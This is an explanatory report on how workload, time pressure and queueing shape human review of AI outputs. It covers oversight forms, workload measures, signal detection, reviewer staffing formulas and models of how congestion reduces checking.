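# Workload, Queues and Thinking Time in Human Review of AI

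## What human review of AI consists of, and why time matters

In human review of AI, a person checks what an AI system proposes or has done, and can change or stop it. For example, a doctor signs off a prescription drafted by software, or a moderator decides whether to take down a post that a filter flagged. Many organisations let an AI system act only if a person reviews it in this way. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define the wider practice, human oversight, as an organisation deliberately assigning people to monitor a system and intervene when they see a risk. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and they include available time among the organisational factors it depends on.

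A person's presence does not prove that review has any effect. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defines "meaningful" and "effective" oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Oversight is "meaningful" when it is active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, rather than a procedural formality or a symbolic gesture. It is "effective" when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, above all by preventing or reducing harm. These are working definitions and have no legal force.

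A reviewer with 400 cases in an eight-hour shift has an average of 72 seconds for each. An hour of breaks reduces that to 63 seconds. If 40 of those cases need five minutes each, the other 360 get less than 37 seconds each. Whether that is enough depends on what the reviewer has to decide. The EDPS points out that confirming that a picture shows a person driving may take less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence.

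### Four forms of review

The most direct form of human review is for a person to approve every action before it takes effect. In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne, and a physician must approve each one for the first 100 patients (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). For that approval to mean anything, the physician has to look at the patient's information, judge whether the treatment fits, and be free to refuse. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) gives four general requirements, which the EDPS adopts: a reviewer needs the means to intervene, the relevant information, the agency to override, and intentions that fit the role. Time is not listed separately, but a reviewer who has no time to read the information meets the information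 requirement only formally.

A second form of human review is checking flagged cases. Software handles most cases and sends the ones that look doubtful or harmful to a person instead of letting the AI's answer stand, which is called deferral. In content moderation, for example, the EDPS describes moderators who must assess flagged material within seconds. The flag is only a reason to look, so the moderator still has to judge the item against the rule and its context. Moderators can catch mistakes only in the cases they receive, and automated systems often fail to detect cases they can't handle reliably, so mistakes the system makes with confidence never reach the queue.

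People may also watch a running system that carries on unless they step in, as the safety driver in a self-driving test car does. They must keep an up-to-date picture of the situation, notice when something departs from it, and take over while there is still time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the field's usual labels, in which a human "in the loop" approves each decision and a human "on the loop" monitors and handles exceptions. It adds that monitoring needs some signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones.

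Users can shift from approving each step to watching the AI work without any formal change of policy. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarises a study by the AI company Anthropic of its coding agent, a program that carries out programming tasks in many steps. Experienced users approved fewer steps one by one but interrupted the agent more often, and the most trusting users let it run for more than forty minutes. Fewer approvals therefore need not mean less supervision, although the number of interruptions does not show how many bad steps went through.

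The last form is to sample finished work. The Utah pilot moves towards this: physicians review decisions after the fact until the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample. The state's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for twelve months and disclaims any endorsement of the technology. A sampling reviewer has to work from cases that represent the whole, reconstruct what happened in each, and get the findings to someone who can change the system. Sampling gives the reviewer more time per case. A reviewer who samples 40 of the 400 cases has twelve minutes for each. The drawbacks, as the EDPS notes, are that harm may already have occurred and that people whose cases fall outside the sample get no check at all.

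### Workload, time pressure and the pull of the AI's answer

Workload is the mental demand on a reviewer, set by the number, difficulty and overlap of tasks. Researchers have never settled on a definition. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, cite a review that counted 68 of them. One of the simpler ones, from the psychologist Christopher Wickens, is the time a task requires divided by the time available. If a careful check takes 90 seconds, 400 cases need ten hours, and in an eight-hour shift the ratio is 1.25. Either cases pile up or the checks get shorter. (Queueing theory, the subject of the next section, shows that trouble starts well before the ratio reaches 1.)

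Thinking time is the time a reviewer spends examining a case before deciding. Reviewers are under time pressure when they have less thinking time than they would otherwise take, or feel that they do. The definition includes the feeling because an hourly target can make reviewers hurry even when their queue is nearly empty.

Three further terms describe ways in which an AI's answer can distort a reviewer's own, and writers often blur them.

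Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself before deciding. The EDPS cites work on aviation by the engineer Mary Cummings, who argued that the bias can be worse when time is critical.

Overreliance is accepting AI advice when it is wrong, so the term refers to a result. *AI, Meet Human* (2024) describes people who monitor a machine too little and end up as "mere executors" of its decisions. The opposite fault, distrusting a system that is right, is called algorithm aversion.

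Anchoring is staying too close to the first answer seen. A reviewer can reject the AI's answer and still be anchored by it. Suppose a loan officer, working alone, would put an applicant's risk at 40 out of 100. The software shows 70, and the officer thinks this is too high and settles on 60. The record shows an override, but most of the software's error remains in the final score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment of this kind, in which people who saw an algorithm's score were no more accurate, and in some conditions their decisions showed a wider racial disparity.

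### How researchers measure workload

The most common tool for measuring workload is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and colleagues at NASA developed in the 1980s. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (how rushed they felt), effort, frustration and their own performance. For each of the fifteen pairs of scales, they also pick the one they think matters more to workload. Each scale is weighted by the number of times it was picked, and the overall score is the weighted average. Many researchers skip the weighting. In *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, Hart (2006) looked at 29 studies that compared the two versions and found that the unweighted one was sometimes more sensitive, sometimes less and sometimes equally sensitive.

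NASA calls the index the gold standard for measuring subjective workload, but it has gaps as a tool for setting caseloads. Hart concedes that what people did just before can affect their ratings, and that research was still a long way from a "redline", a score above which workload is too high. Ratings also don't always match performance. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) compiled results from ten measures of performance on demanding tasks. People who reported a higher workload did worse on only four of the measures, while people's ratings of their own performance tracked their actual performance on seven. The questionnaire does detect workload that an observer would miss. Hart notes that a dull monitoring task on which almost nothing happens can carry an extremely high workload.

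Secondary tasks measure workload without asking reviewers to rate it. While reviewing, the person also responds to an occasional probe, for instance by pressing a key when a tone sounds. Slower responses suggest less spare capacity, even when the main work looks unaffected. But the probe may draw on a different kind of attention from the review itself. According to Wickens's theory of multiple resources, which Babaei and colleagues summarise, listening interferes less with reading than a second visual task would, so a tone may understate the load on somebody reading case files. The probe also adds to the reviewer's work, which makes it awkward to use in a live workplace.

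Response times are the easiest measure to collect, because most review software already logs them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends tracking how long reviewers spend on each case, approvals per hour, the age of the queue and the rate of overrides. Time per case is ambiguous on its own, since a four-second review may be a reflexive click or an expert handling an obvious case, and a four-minute review may involve hard thought or a phone call. None of these figures measures whether the decision was right.

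### Misses and false alarms

A reviewer can go wrong in two ways. A miss lets a wrong or harmful output through; a false alarm stops or changes one that was fine. The miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that get through, and no approval rate can reveal it. If 99% of outputs are fine, approving 99% may be exactly right. Take 1,000 outputs of which 10 are wrong, and five imaginary reviewers:

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs stopped (of 10) | Good outputs stopped (of 990) | Approval rate |
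|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Rejects ten at random | 0.1 on average | 9.9 on average | 99% |
| Makes no mistakes | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| Reads with a suspicious eye | 8 | 20 | 97.2% |
| Reads with a lenient eye | 5 | 2 | 99.3% |

The random reviewer and the faultless one have the same approval rate. Their miss rates are 99% and zero.

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that deals with picking signals out of noise, explains the last two rows. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) applies it to people working with automated systems and keeps two quantities apart: sensitivity, the ability to tell bad cases from good, and the criterion, the amount of evidence a person wants before acting. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas for people checking AI-assisted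 work. With H for the share of errors caught and F for the share of good outputs wrongly stopped,

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

where Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, d′ is sensitivity and c the criterion. The suspicious and the lenient reviewer both have a d′ of about 2.9. They are equally good at telling right from wrong. The lenient one simply demands more evidence before objecting (c is about 1.4, against 0.6) and so misses five errors where the other misses two.

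Leniency can be reasonable when errors are rare. Suppose one output in a hundred is wrong, a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, and correct decisions of either kind are equally valuable. The best policy is then to object only when the evidence is at least 99 times as likely for a wrong output as for a good one. Where a miss does far more harm, as with a dangerous prescription, reviewers should object on weaker evidence. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* argues that a test that scores only the errors caught rewards indiscriminate suspicion, because it doesn't penalize false alarms.

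Time pressure could make reviewers miss more problems in two ways. A hurried reviewer may read less and become worse at telling bad outputs from good ones, or may see the same warning signs but let them go because objecting takes longer than clicking to approve. More thinking time would help with the first problem, but making it easier to object might work better for the second.

An external audit cited by the EDPS found that Spanish police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The EDPS acknowledges that this may reflect trust in the tool, but questions how independent the officers' judgement was. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing which recommendations were wrong. Reid and colleagues suggest inserting known errors into the cases reviewers see, or taking past cases, establishing the right answers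 with ample time, and comparing them with what reviewers catch under their normal load.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic explanation of why review is hard in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about chemical plants, power stations and cockpits. Bainbridge describes designers who regard human operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can, leaving the operators to monitor the machine and take over when something unusual happens.

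People are poorly suited to both jobs. Citing earlier laboratory work, Bainbridge holds that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Psychologists call the fall in detection the vigilance decrement. Taking over requires more skill than routine running, because something has probably gone wrong, but skill fades without use. It also requires a feel for the current state of the plant, which manual operators would get by coming in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift. An operator who has to act at once has minimal information. Bainbridge also calls it "an impossible task" for the operator to judge whether the computer's decisions are acceptable, since the company installed the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator.

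The paper draws on other people's studies and on industrial experience, and some parts of it apply to AI better than others. A loan file, unlike a reactor, waits while someone reads it. Some AI output is also easier to check than to produce, as when a programmer can run a test. The argument about hard cases applies well to AI and bears directly on thinking time. Suppose a caseworker handles 100 cases a day, 90 easy ones at three minutes each and 10 hard ones at thirteen, for an average of four minutes. If an AI system takes over the easy cases and the manager still allows four minutes a case, each hard case gets less than a third of the time it used to get.

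To counter fading skill, Bainbridge proposed letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Reid and colleagues, writing 43 years later, recommend much the same for AI agents, with some decisions reserved for humans.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show what follows from given assumptions. For example, if ten hours of checking arrive in every eight-hour shift, the backlog grows no matter who the reviewers are. But theory cannot establish that a careful check takes 90 seconds, or predict what reviewers will skip when they fall behind.

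Experiments can show whether shorter time limits cause reviewers to miss more errors, because researchers can assign the limits at random. Researchers can also plant the errors, so they know how many there were to find. But these experiments are usually unrealistic, with short sessions, volunteers who have little at stake, and errors that are much more common than in ordinary work.

Workplace records cover real caseloads over months or years, and can show how thinking time changes as a queue lengthens. They seldom include the correct decision for each case. Reviewers also take longer on hard cases and get them wrong more often, so slow review may look worse than fast review in these records even where extra time helps.

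Case reports show in detail how a particular check failed, including pressures that logs don't record, such as a manager who discourages overrides. They cannot show how often such failures happen, or how many teams with the same caseload avoided them. The public record is also skewed. Reid and colleagues find that incident databases capture harms only once they are public, and mainly the dramatic ones, while subtler failures that organisations discover internally go largely unreported.

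## How queues build up and how many reviewers are needed

Cases can wait an hour for review even when the reviewer has enough time in the day to handle them all, because cases arrive unevenly and some take much longer than others. The time a reviewer spends idle when the queue is empty can't be recovered when cases pile up later. Queueing theory, the branch of probability that deals with waiting lines, gives the length of these waits.

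### One reviewer

The arrival rate, λ, is the number of cases that reach the reviewer per hour. Multiplying it by the average review time, τ, gives the work arriving per hour, and dividing that by the work the reviewer can do in an hour gives the utilisation, ρ. Twelve cases an hour at 4 minutes each make 48 minutes of work, so ρ is 0.8. If ρ is 1 or more, the backlog keeps growing. Below 1, the average wait settles at a value that the mathematicians Felix Pollaczek and Aleksandr Khinchin worked out in the early 1930s for a single server and random arrivals. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, write it as a product of three factors:

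$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\times\frac{1+c^2}{2}\times\tau$$

W is the average time a case waits before its review begins, and c² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their mean.

The congestion factor, ρ/(1−ρ), is the reviewer's busy time divided by their idle time. It is 4 for a reviewer who is busy 80% of the time, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%, so it rises faster as idle time shrinks.

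The variability factor, (1+c²)/2, measures how much review times vary. It is 1/2 if every review takes the same time and 1 if review times are exponentially distributed, meaning that most are short and a few are very long. Waits are twice as long in the second case for the same average review time. Variation lengthens waits because a long review delays every case behind it, and more cases arrive during a long review than during a short one.

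The mean review time, τ, sets the scale. It also enters ρ, so shortening reviews reduces the wait twice over.

Suppose cases arrive at random and review times are exponentially distributed with an average of 4 minutes. One reviewer then has these queues:

| Cases per hour | Utilisation | Average wait | Cases waiting, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 2.7 minutes | 0.3 |
| 9 | 60% | 6 minutes | 0.9 |
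| 12 | 80% | 16 minutes | 3.2 |
| 13 | 87% | 26 minutes | 5.6 |
| 14 | 93% | 56 minutes | 13.1 |

When 14 cases arrive an hour instead of 12, the reviewer has a sixth more work, but cases wait three and a half times as long, even though the reviewer is still idle for four minutes in an average hour.

Now suppose the reviewer facing 14 cases an hour takes 3 minutes over each instead of 4. Utilisation falls to 70% and the average wait drops from 56 minutes to 7. Few other measures could do this by the afternoon, and it costs nothing that anyone will notice that day. The backlog is on everybody's screen, while the errors that a fourth minute would have caught turn up weeks later or never. A manager who sets a target of 20 cases an hour and a reviewer who simply wants to get home on time will both be tempted to take the time out of thinking. (Whether staff really do speed up under load is a question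 for workplace records.)

### Teams and shared queues

If two such reviewers have separate queues, each receiving 14 cases an hour, cases wait an average of 56 minutes. If they share one queue of 28 cases an hour, the average wait falls to about 27 minutes, though nobody works faster and utilisation is still 93%. The wait is shorter because neither reviewer sits idle while cases wait for the other, as can happen with separate queues.

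The formula for a shared queue goes back to the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang, who studied telephone exchanges. It starts from the offered load, R, which is the arrival rate times the average review time. Here that is 28 × 4 = 112 minutes of work an hour, or 1.87 reviewers' worth. With s reviewers, utilisation is R/s, and the tutorial by van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, gives the probability that an arriving case has to wait, and the average wait, as

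$$C = \frac{R^s/s!}{(1-\rho)\sum_{k=0}^{s-1} R^k/k! \; + \; R^s/s!}, \qquad W = \frac{C\,\tau}{s(1-\rho)}$$

With two reviewers, 90% of cases have to wait. A third reviewer brings that down to 38% and the average wait to 1.4 minutes.

To derive a head count, an organisation should fix the thinking time first, by finding out how long a careful check takes. If it starts from the head count instead, thinking time becomes whatever is left over. With 28 cases an hour in a shared queue, the options look like this:

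| Thinking time per case | Offered load | Reviewers | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 1.4 | 2 | 70% | 2.9 minutes |
| 4 minutes | 1.87 | 2 | 93% | 27 minutes |
| 4 minutes | 1.87 | 3 | 62% | 1.4 minutes |
| 6 minutes | 2.8 | 3 | 93% | 26 minutes |
| 6 minutes | 2.8 | 4 | 70% | 2.1 minutes |

Hiring a third reviewer or cutting each review to 3 minutes gets the wait under 3 minutes, and cutting review time costs no extra money. Anyone who watches only the waiting time will see little difference between the two.

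The head counts include only people who are reviewing at a given time. If meetings, training, breaks and leave take up a fifth of paid hours, keeping three people reviewing takes 3.75 full-time staff. If one person in the team of three is absent without cover, the queue builds up as it does for the two-person team.

### Why a team needs spare capacity

Three reviewers for 1.87 reviewers' worth of work can look like overstaffing, since each is idle 38% of the time. But that slack is what absorbs the bursts. How much of it a team needs depends on its size. Random arrivals fluctuate by roughly the square root of their average number, so the spare capacity has to grow with the square root of the load:

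$$s = R + \beta\sqrt{R}$$

A larger β shortens waits. *The restricted Erlang-R Queue* (2016), which deals with customers who return for further service, notes that approximations of this kind are accurate even for small systems. If the caseload grows tenfold, to 280 an hour, the offered load is 18.7, and 22 reviewers keep the share of cases that wait at 36%, close to the small team's 38%. The large team needs 3.3 spare reviewers, about three times the small team's 1.1, to handle ten times the work.

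Large teams can therefore be much busier than small ones without long waits. Twenty reviewers who share a queue at 93% utilisation have an average wait of 2 minutes, compared with 56 minutes for a lone reviewer at the same utilisation. No single utilisation target suits every team, at least for waiting times.

How long a case can wait for review depends partly on how long the action can still be undone. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for controlling AI agents while they run, compares that time with the expected wait. If the wait is longer, review comes too late to be effective, even in a stable queue. In Besanson's example, purchase orders of €50,000 or more need a person's approval within ten minutes, and the system refuses them if nobody answers. In the queues above, with 28 cases arriving an hour, about 65% of cases would wait longer than ten minutes if two reviewers shared the work,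 and about 2% would if three did.

Refusing by default keeps unreviewed actions from going ahead, but understaffing then harms the people whose orders lapse. Besanson also points out that the rule for calling in a human and the number of reviewers have to be set together, because a stricter rule sends more cases to the same reviewers.

Reid and colleagues propose that an organisation set a cap on the review load that one person can sustain in a given period, with a separate cap for each level of risk. When the load exceeds the cap, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers, and they do not list shorter reviews as an option.

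*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) shows that when an institution has fixed capacity to review AI-assisted submissions and demand grows steadily, the backlog stays bounded only if the share of submissions admitted to review falls towards zero. If output doubles every year and the team doesn't grow, the reviewed share has to halve every year. The organisation then needs a rule for choosing which cases join the queue, which is a separate problem from staffing.

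### When AI saves time and lengthens the queue

So far the review time has been a given. Bartolucci and Vivo ask what happens to it when a team stops doing cases by hand and reviews AI drafts instead. Some errors get past the reviewer and come back as corrections, complaints or repairs. In their model, the human time an AI-drafted case takes is

$$T_A = r + M R$$

where r is the review time, M is 1 if an error escapes and 0 if not, and R (no longer the offered load) is the time it takes to put the error right. The chance that an error escapes falls as review gets longer, with diminishing returns:

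$$p(r) = p_\infty + (p_0 - p_\infty)e^{-\kappa r}$$

Here p₀ is the chance with no review, p∞ is the part that no amount of review would remove, and κ is the reviewer's skill at checking. The average human time per case is τ_A = r + p(r)μ_R, where μ_R is the average repair time.

In the main illustration, a case done by hand takes an hour on average, with little variation (c² is 0.10). With AI, every draft gets half an hour of review, and 15% contain an error that escapes and has to be repaired. The average human time per case falls by 15% to 0.85 hours (51 minutes), which implies that a repair takes about 2 hours 20 minutes. But most cases now take exactly 30 minutes and a few take several hours, so c² rises to 1.25.

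Comparing the two waiting times gives the condition under which AI shortens the queue:

$$\frac{1+c_A^2}{1+c_H^2} < \frac{\tau_H^2\,(1-\rho_A)}{\tau_A^2\,(1-\rho_H)}$$

The subscripts stand for AI-assisted and human-only work, so ρ_A and ρ_H are the team's utilisation with and without AI. The left side is the increase in unevenness. The right side is how much unevenness can increase without lengthening the wait, which is large if AI saves a lot of time or if the team was close to overload before. If AI reduces the average time per case but the condition fails, the wait gets longer. Bartolucci and Vivo call this the variance wedge.

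With the numbers from the illustration and a team that is busy half the time when it works by hand, the left side is 2.05 and the right side is 1.59. The condition therefore fails, and the average wait rises from 33 minutes to 42. At 90% utilisation the condition holds, and the wait falls from about five hours to about three. The change from a longer wait to a shorter one comes at 76% utilisation.

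The more time an AI saves on average, the more its task times can vary before waits get longer. In another of their illustrations, work done by hand has a c² of 0.5 and the team is busy 20% of the time. An AI that halves the average time can then have a c² of up to 5.75 without lengthening waits, while one that saves only 10% has to stay below 0.9.

When all cases are alike, sending a larger share through the AI either steadily shortens the wait or steadily lengthens it, so the wait is shortest when either all cases or none go through the AI. Bartolucci and Vivo expect this to change when some cases suit the AI better than others.

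The formula exaggerates the wedge because it treats a review and its later repair as a single unbroken job, while in practice the repair usually comes back separately. If repairs returned at random times as separate jobs, the crossover in the main illustration would drop from 76% to about 52% utilisation. At 50% utilisation, the wait would then be about 33 minutes with or without AI, although a case that came back would wait twice. The direction of the effect stays the same at low utilisation, but its size depends on how repairs reach the team.

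### Why a congested reviewer checks less

Reviewers don't give every draft the same time, and Bartolucci and Vivo also model how they might divide it. After a quick look, the reviewer puts the chance that a draft contains an error at π. An escaped error costs K. Each unit of review time costs θ, because everything else in the queue has to wait while the reviewer reads. For simplicity, they let enough review catch any error. The reviewer then chooses the review time r that makes the total cost as small as possible:

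$$\theta r + K\pi e^{-\kappa r}$$

The solution is a threshold, π* = θ/(κK). Drafts that look less risky than this go through unchecked. For the rest, the best review time is

$$r^* = \frac{1}{\kappa}\log\frac{\kappa K\pi}{\theta}$$

In other words, the reviewer keeps reading until the remaining chance of an error has come down to the threshold, and then stops.

When the queue gets longer, θ rises, and the threshold rises with it. The reviewer then lets more drafts through unread and spends less time checking the rest. θ in turn depends on how much time everyone spends reviewing, so Bartolucci and Vivo look for the value of θ, the penalty on review time, that is consistent with the congestion the reviewing causes.

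One comparison looks at two workplaces with the same arrival rate, one of which gets more risky-looking drafts. The extra review and repair work in the riskier workplace raises utilisation from 50% to 62% and more than doubles the average wait. The threshold rises from 10.6% to 32.9%. A draft with a 50% chance of containing an error gets 73% less review time there, and the reviewer is left with a 33% chance of still being wrong instead of 11%.

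The miss rate rises even without laziness, fatigue or automation bias, and even if the reviewer is rational in the sense of minimising a sum that includes a penalty for delay. If this happens in a real team, telling reviewers to be more careful would do little unless it changed the penalties they face. Extra staff would lower θ. Better tools or training would raise κ, and doubling κ halves the threshold for any given θ.

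The model probably overstates how far the threshold climbs, because K stays the same however long the queue is. When missed errors come back to the same team, a miss also does more harm if the team is busy, which is a reason to keep checking. Bartolucci and Vivo call it plausible, but not automatic, that a heavier load raises θ. Their equation can also have several solutions, and they report the least congested one. The results are calculated from chosen numbers, and nobody has yet fitted the model to the records of a real review team.

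### When AI relieves an overloaded team

A team whose utilisation is above 1 has a different problem, since its backlog grows every day. AI can stop the growth on two conditions. An AI-drafted case has to take less human time in total than a case done by hand, including review and expected repairs:

$$r + p(r)\mu_R < \tau_H$$

And a large enough share of the cases, x, has to go through the AI:

$$x > \frac{\lambda\tau_H - C}{\lambda(\tau_H - \tau_A)}$$

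C is now the team's capacity, in hours of attention per hour. Suppose one person receives 16 cases an hour and each takes 4 minutes by hand, which makes 64 minutes of work an hour. If AI cuts the average to 3.4 minutes per case, the same 15% saving as before, at least 42% of the cases have to go through it to stabilise the queue. At 18 cases an hour, the backlog keeps growing even if every case goes through the AI, because each hour still brings 61 minutes of work.

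Neither condition includes the AI's drafting speed. A system that drafts a legal letter in four seconds does not reduce the workload if checking and repairing the letter takes as long as writing it did. Waits can also be long in a stable queue, because the conditions cover only averages, and waits also depend on variation around those averages.

The result depends on measuring repairs accurately. If customers, auditors or another department deal with the missed errors, the reviewing team's figures understate the AI's cost. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore recommend tracking cases after they leave the team, for long enough to catch the rare expensive failures.

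### Whether a team is one pool

Bartolucci and Vivo treat the whole team as one fast worker. This is close enough for two people sharing 28 cases an hour, since it gives a 28-minute wait and Erlang's formula gives 27. A more serious problem is that reviewers are rarely interchangeable. Suppose only one member of the team of three, a senior reviewer, may decide hard cases. Seven of the 28 cases each hour are hard and take 8 minutes on average, and the other 21 average 2 minutes 40 seconds. The overall average is still 4 minutes and the team's utilisation is still 62%, but the senior reviewer is busy 93% of the time. Hard cases wait almost two hours, while easy ones wait less than a minute. Bartolucci and Vivo name layered review as one of the most important extensions their model needs.

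People may also work more slowly with a shared queue. In *Humans Are Not Machines* (Shunko, Niederhoff and Rosokha, 2018), participants played supermarket cashiers alongside three simulated colleagues. In the online version, the median time per customer was 18.0 seconds with a shared queue and 15.6 seconds with separate ones. A 15% slowdown like this would push the two reviewers with 28 cases an hour past full utilisation. But *Replication Report for “Humans Are Not Machines”* (Long and Tong, 2023) describes two repeats, with 246 and 252 participants, that found no significant difference. The times with shared and separate queues were 21.9 and 21.7 seconds in one repeat, and 24.2 and 24.6 seconds in the other. Participants in the repeats were slower overall, so their queues were probably longer, which may have hidden an effect. Given these mixed results, the original experiment is a weak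 reason to give up a shared queue.

Hospital records suggest that separate queues can work better than a pooled one for some kinds of work. *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* analyses an emergency department's patient records from 2007 to 2010. When each physician had a separate queue of patients, the average stay was 17% shorter and the average wait 9% shorter than under a pooled system. Interviews and observation suggested that physicians with their own patients took more responsibility for moving them through the department. Emergency patients need attention several times over some hours, a process that physicians can speed up but that has no equivalent for a moderator who decides on a post in half a minute. The finding therefore seems most relevant to reviewers who follow a case over days, or who supervise the same AI agent throughout a long task.

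Separate streams can also help when cases differ in kind. *One at a Time?* (2026), another emergency department study, cites work by Saghafian and colleagues in which a fast track for minor cases shortened those patients' wait to be seen.

### Whether cases arrive at random

The formulas assume that cases arrive independently, but with AI systems they often don't. A faulty update can produce hundreds of doubtful outputs within an hour, and a batch job may deliver all its output at midnight. In *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), simulated requests for human help rise in proportion to the work that AI agents complete, and rise further as defects accumulate in the code.

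An approximation by the mathematician John Kingman allows for bursts. It replaces the 1 in the variability factor with c_a², the variance of the gaps between arrivals divided by the square of their mean:

$$W \approx \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\times\frac{c_a^2+c^2}{2}\times\tau$$

Random arrivals have a c_a² of 1. If c_a² is 3, cases sent to the lone reviewer at 14 an hour wait an average of 112 minutes instead of 56. The approximation is most accurate for busy queues. An organisation can calculate c_a² from the arrival times in its own logs.

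The figures are also long-run averages. At 93% utilisation, a queue that starts empty takes tens of working hours to approach its long-run average length, so waits would be shorter than the formula gives if the reviewer began every shift with no backlog. If unfinished cases carry over to the next morning, the long-run figure is the better guide.

### Whether reviewers tire

Queueing models usually assume that reviewers work at a constant speed, and many also assume constant accuracy. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which models human reviewers as a queue behind an AI system, assumes that their work is perfect. It acknowledges that if the model included fatigue, sending reviewers too many cases would make their decisions worse as well as delay them.

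Earlier studies of air traffic control and of operators redirecting missiles found that delays rose or performance fell once people were busy more than about 70% of the time. *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control Task* (Lee, Kolling and Lewis, 2011) tested this relationship more closely. Twenty-eight students set the speeds of simulated aircraft to prevent collisions, in stretches of work separated by breaks of 8 to 30 seconds. Errors rose in a straight line with utilisation, the share of time participants had been busy since the start of their latest break, with no sudden jump at 70%. On the fitted line, the chance of an error was 28% when participants had been busy for a third of that time and 36% at nine tenths. Errors didn't build up from one stretch to the next, which suggests that even short breaks let people recover fully. But utilisation measured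 this way rises with time since the last break, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Each trial also lasted no more than 20 minutes, too short to show the tiredness of a full shift.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) assumes instead that a reviewer's accuracy depends on all the cases handled so far, and it leaves out short-term recovery. The choice of assumption affects staffing, because reviewers need gaps between cases if a short break restores their accuracy, but a limit on cases per day if tiredness accumulates.

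Tired reviewers may also become slower. Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, model an operator whose speed depends on how busy they have recently been. They prove that holding back each new task until recent utilisation falls below a set level lets the operator keep up with the highest possible arrival rate. If speed drops steeply enough at high utilisation, an operator given these pauses finishes more tasks per hour than one who works without stopping. The proof assumes evenly spaced arrivals and covers only speed, so it doesn't establish that pauses reduce errors.

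Fatigue weakens the case for running large teams at high utilisation. If waiting time were the only concern, 22 reviewers could handle 280 cases an hour while busy 85% of the time. Keeping each reviewer busy less than 70% of the time would require 27 reviewers.

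## Models of which cases to review and how long to spend on each

Staffing determines how many minutes of review a team has in a day, but not which cases a person reviews or how long they spend on each. Researchers have mostly modelled these two decisions separately. The models of how long to spend on a case come largely from medical diagnosis, where a doctor can often order another test.

### How long to look

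*Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun, 2013) models a service such as a clinic, where a clinician runs imperfect tests one after another to find out which of two types each patient is, such as ill or healthy. Each extra test makes the diagnosis more reliable but makes everyone in the queue wait longer. After each result, the clinician updates the probability that the patient is ill. The best policy is to keep testing while that probability lies within an interval, which narrows as the queue grows, and to decide once it falls outside.

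Suppose each test is right 80% of the time and half of all patients are ill. One positive result raises the probability of illness to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. A positive followed by a negative brings it back to 50%. With nobody waiting, the clinician might keep testing while the probability is between 10% and 90%, and so stop only when positive results outnumber negative ones by two, or the reverse. This takes 2.9 tests on average, and 6% of the diagnoses are wrong. With a long queue, the clinician might keep testing only while the probability is between 25% and 75%. Each case then takes one test, and 20% of the diagnoses are wrong.

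For someone checking an AI system's work, a "test" could be opening a source document, running a piece of code or phoning an applicant. The model implies that the right amount of checking for a given case depends on who else is waiting.

Without a queue, the base rate (the share of patients who are ill) matters only as the starting point for the clinician's estimate. When patients are waiting, it also affects the interval, which should be narrower if patients are hard to classify in advance, presumably because those in the queue will need a lot of testing too.

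Congestion can make it right to decide against the test results. Suppose only 10% of patients are ill and the first test is positive. The probability of illness is then 31%. A clinician with an empty waiting room would test again, but one with a full waiting room might stop testing and treat the patient as healthy despite the positive result. An auditor who saw only that file would probably call the decision negligent.

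### What people did in a laboratory

*Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Kremer and de Véricourt, 2023) tested whether people behave as such a model recommends. Participants decided when to stop gathering information on a case while other cases piled up. They stopped too early when the queue was short and gathering more information had little downside. When the queue was long, the optimal policy called for diagnosing some cases without a test or before a test result came back, and participants were too slow to do either. Compared with that policy, they made more diagnostic errors and had higher congestion costs.

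Participants in the experiment adjusted too little to the length of the queue. When it was long, they gathered more information than was optimal, so rushing under load was not what hurt their accuracy. They lost accuracy when the queue was short and they had time to spare. These results compare participants with an optimum, so they don't rule out that people sped up as the queue grew.

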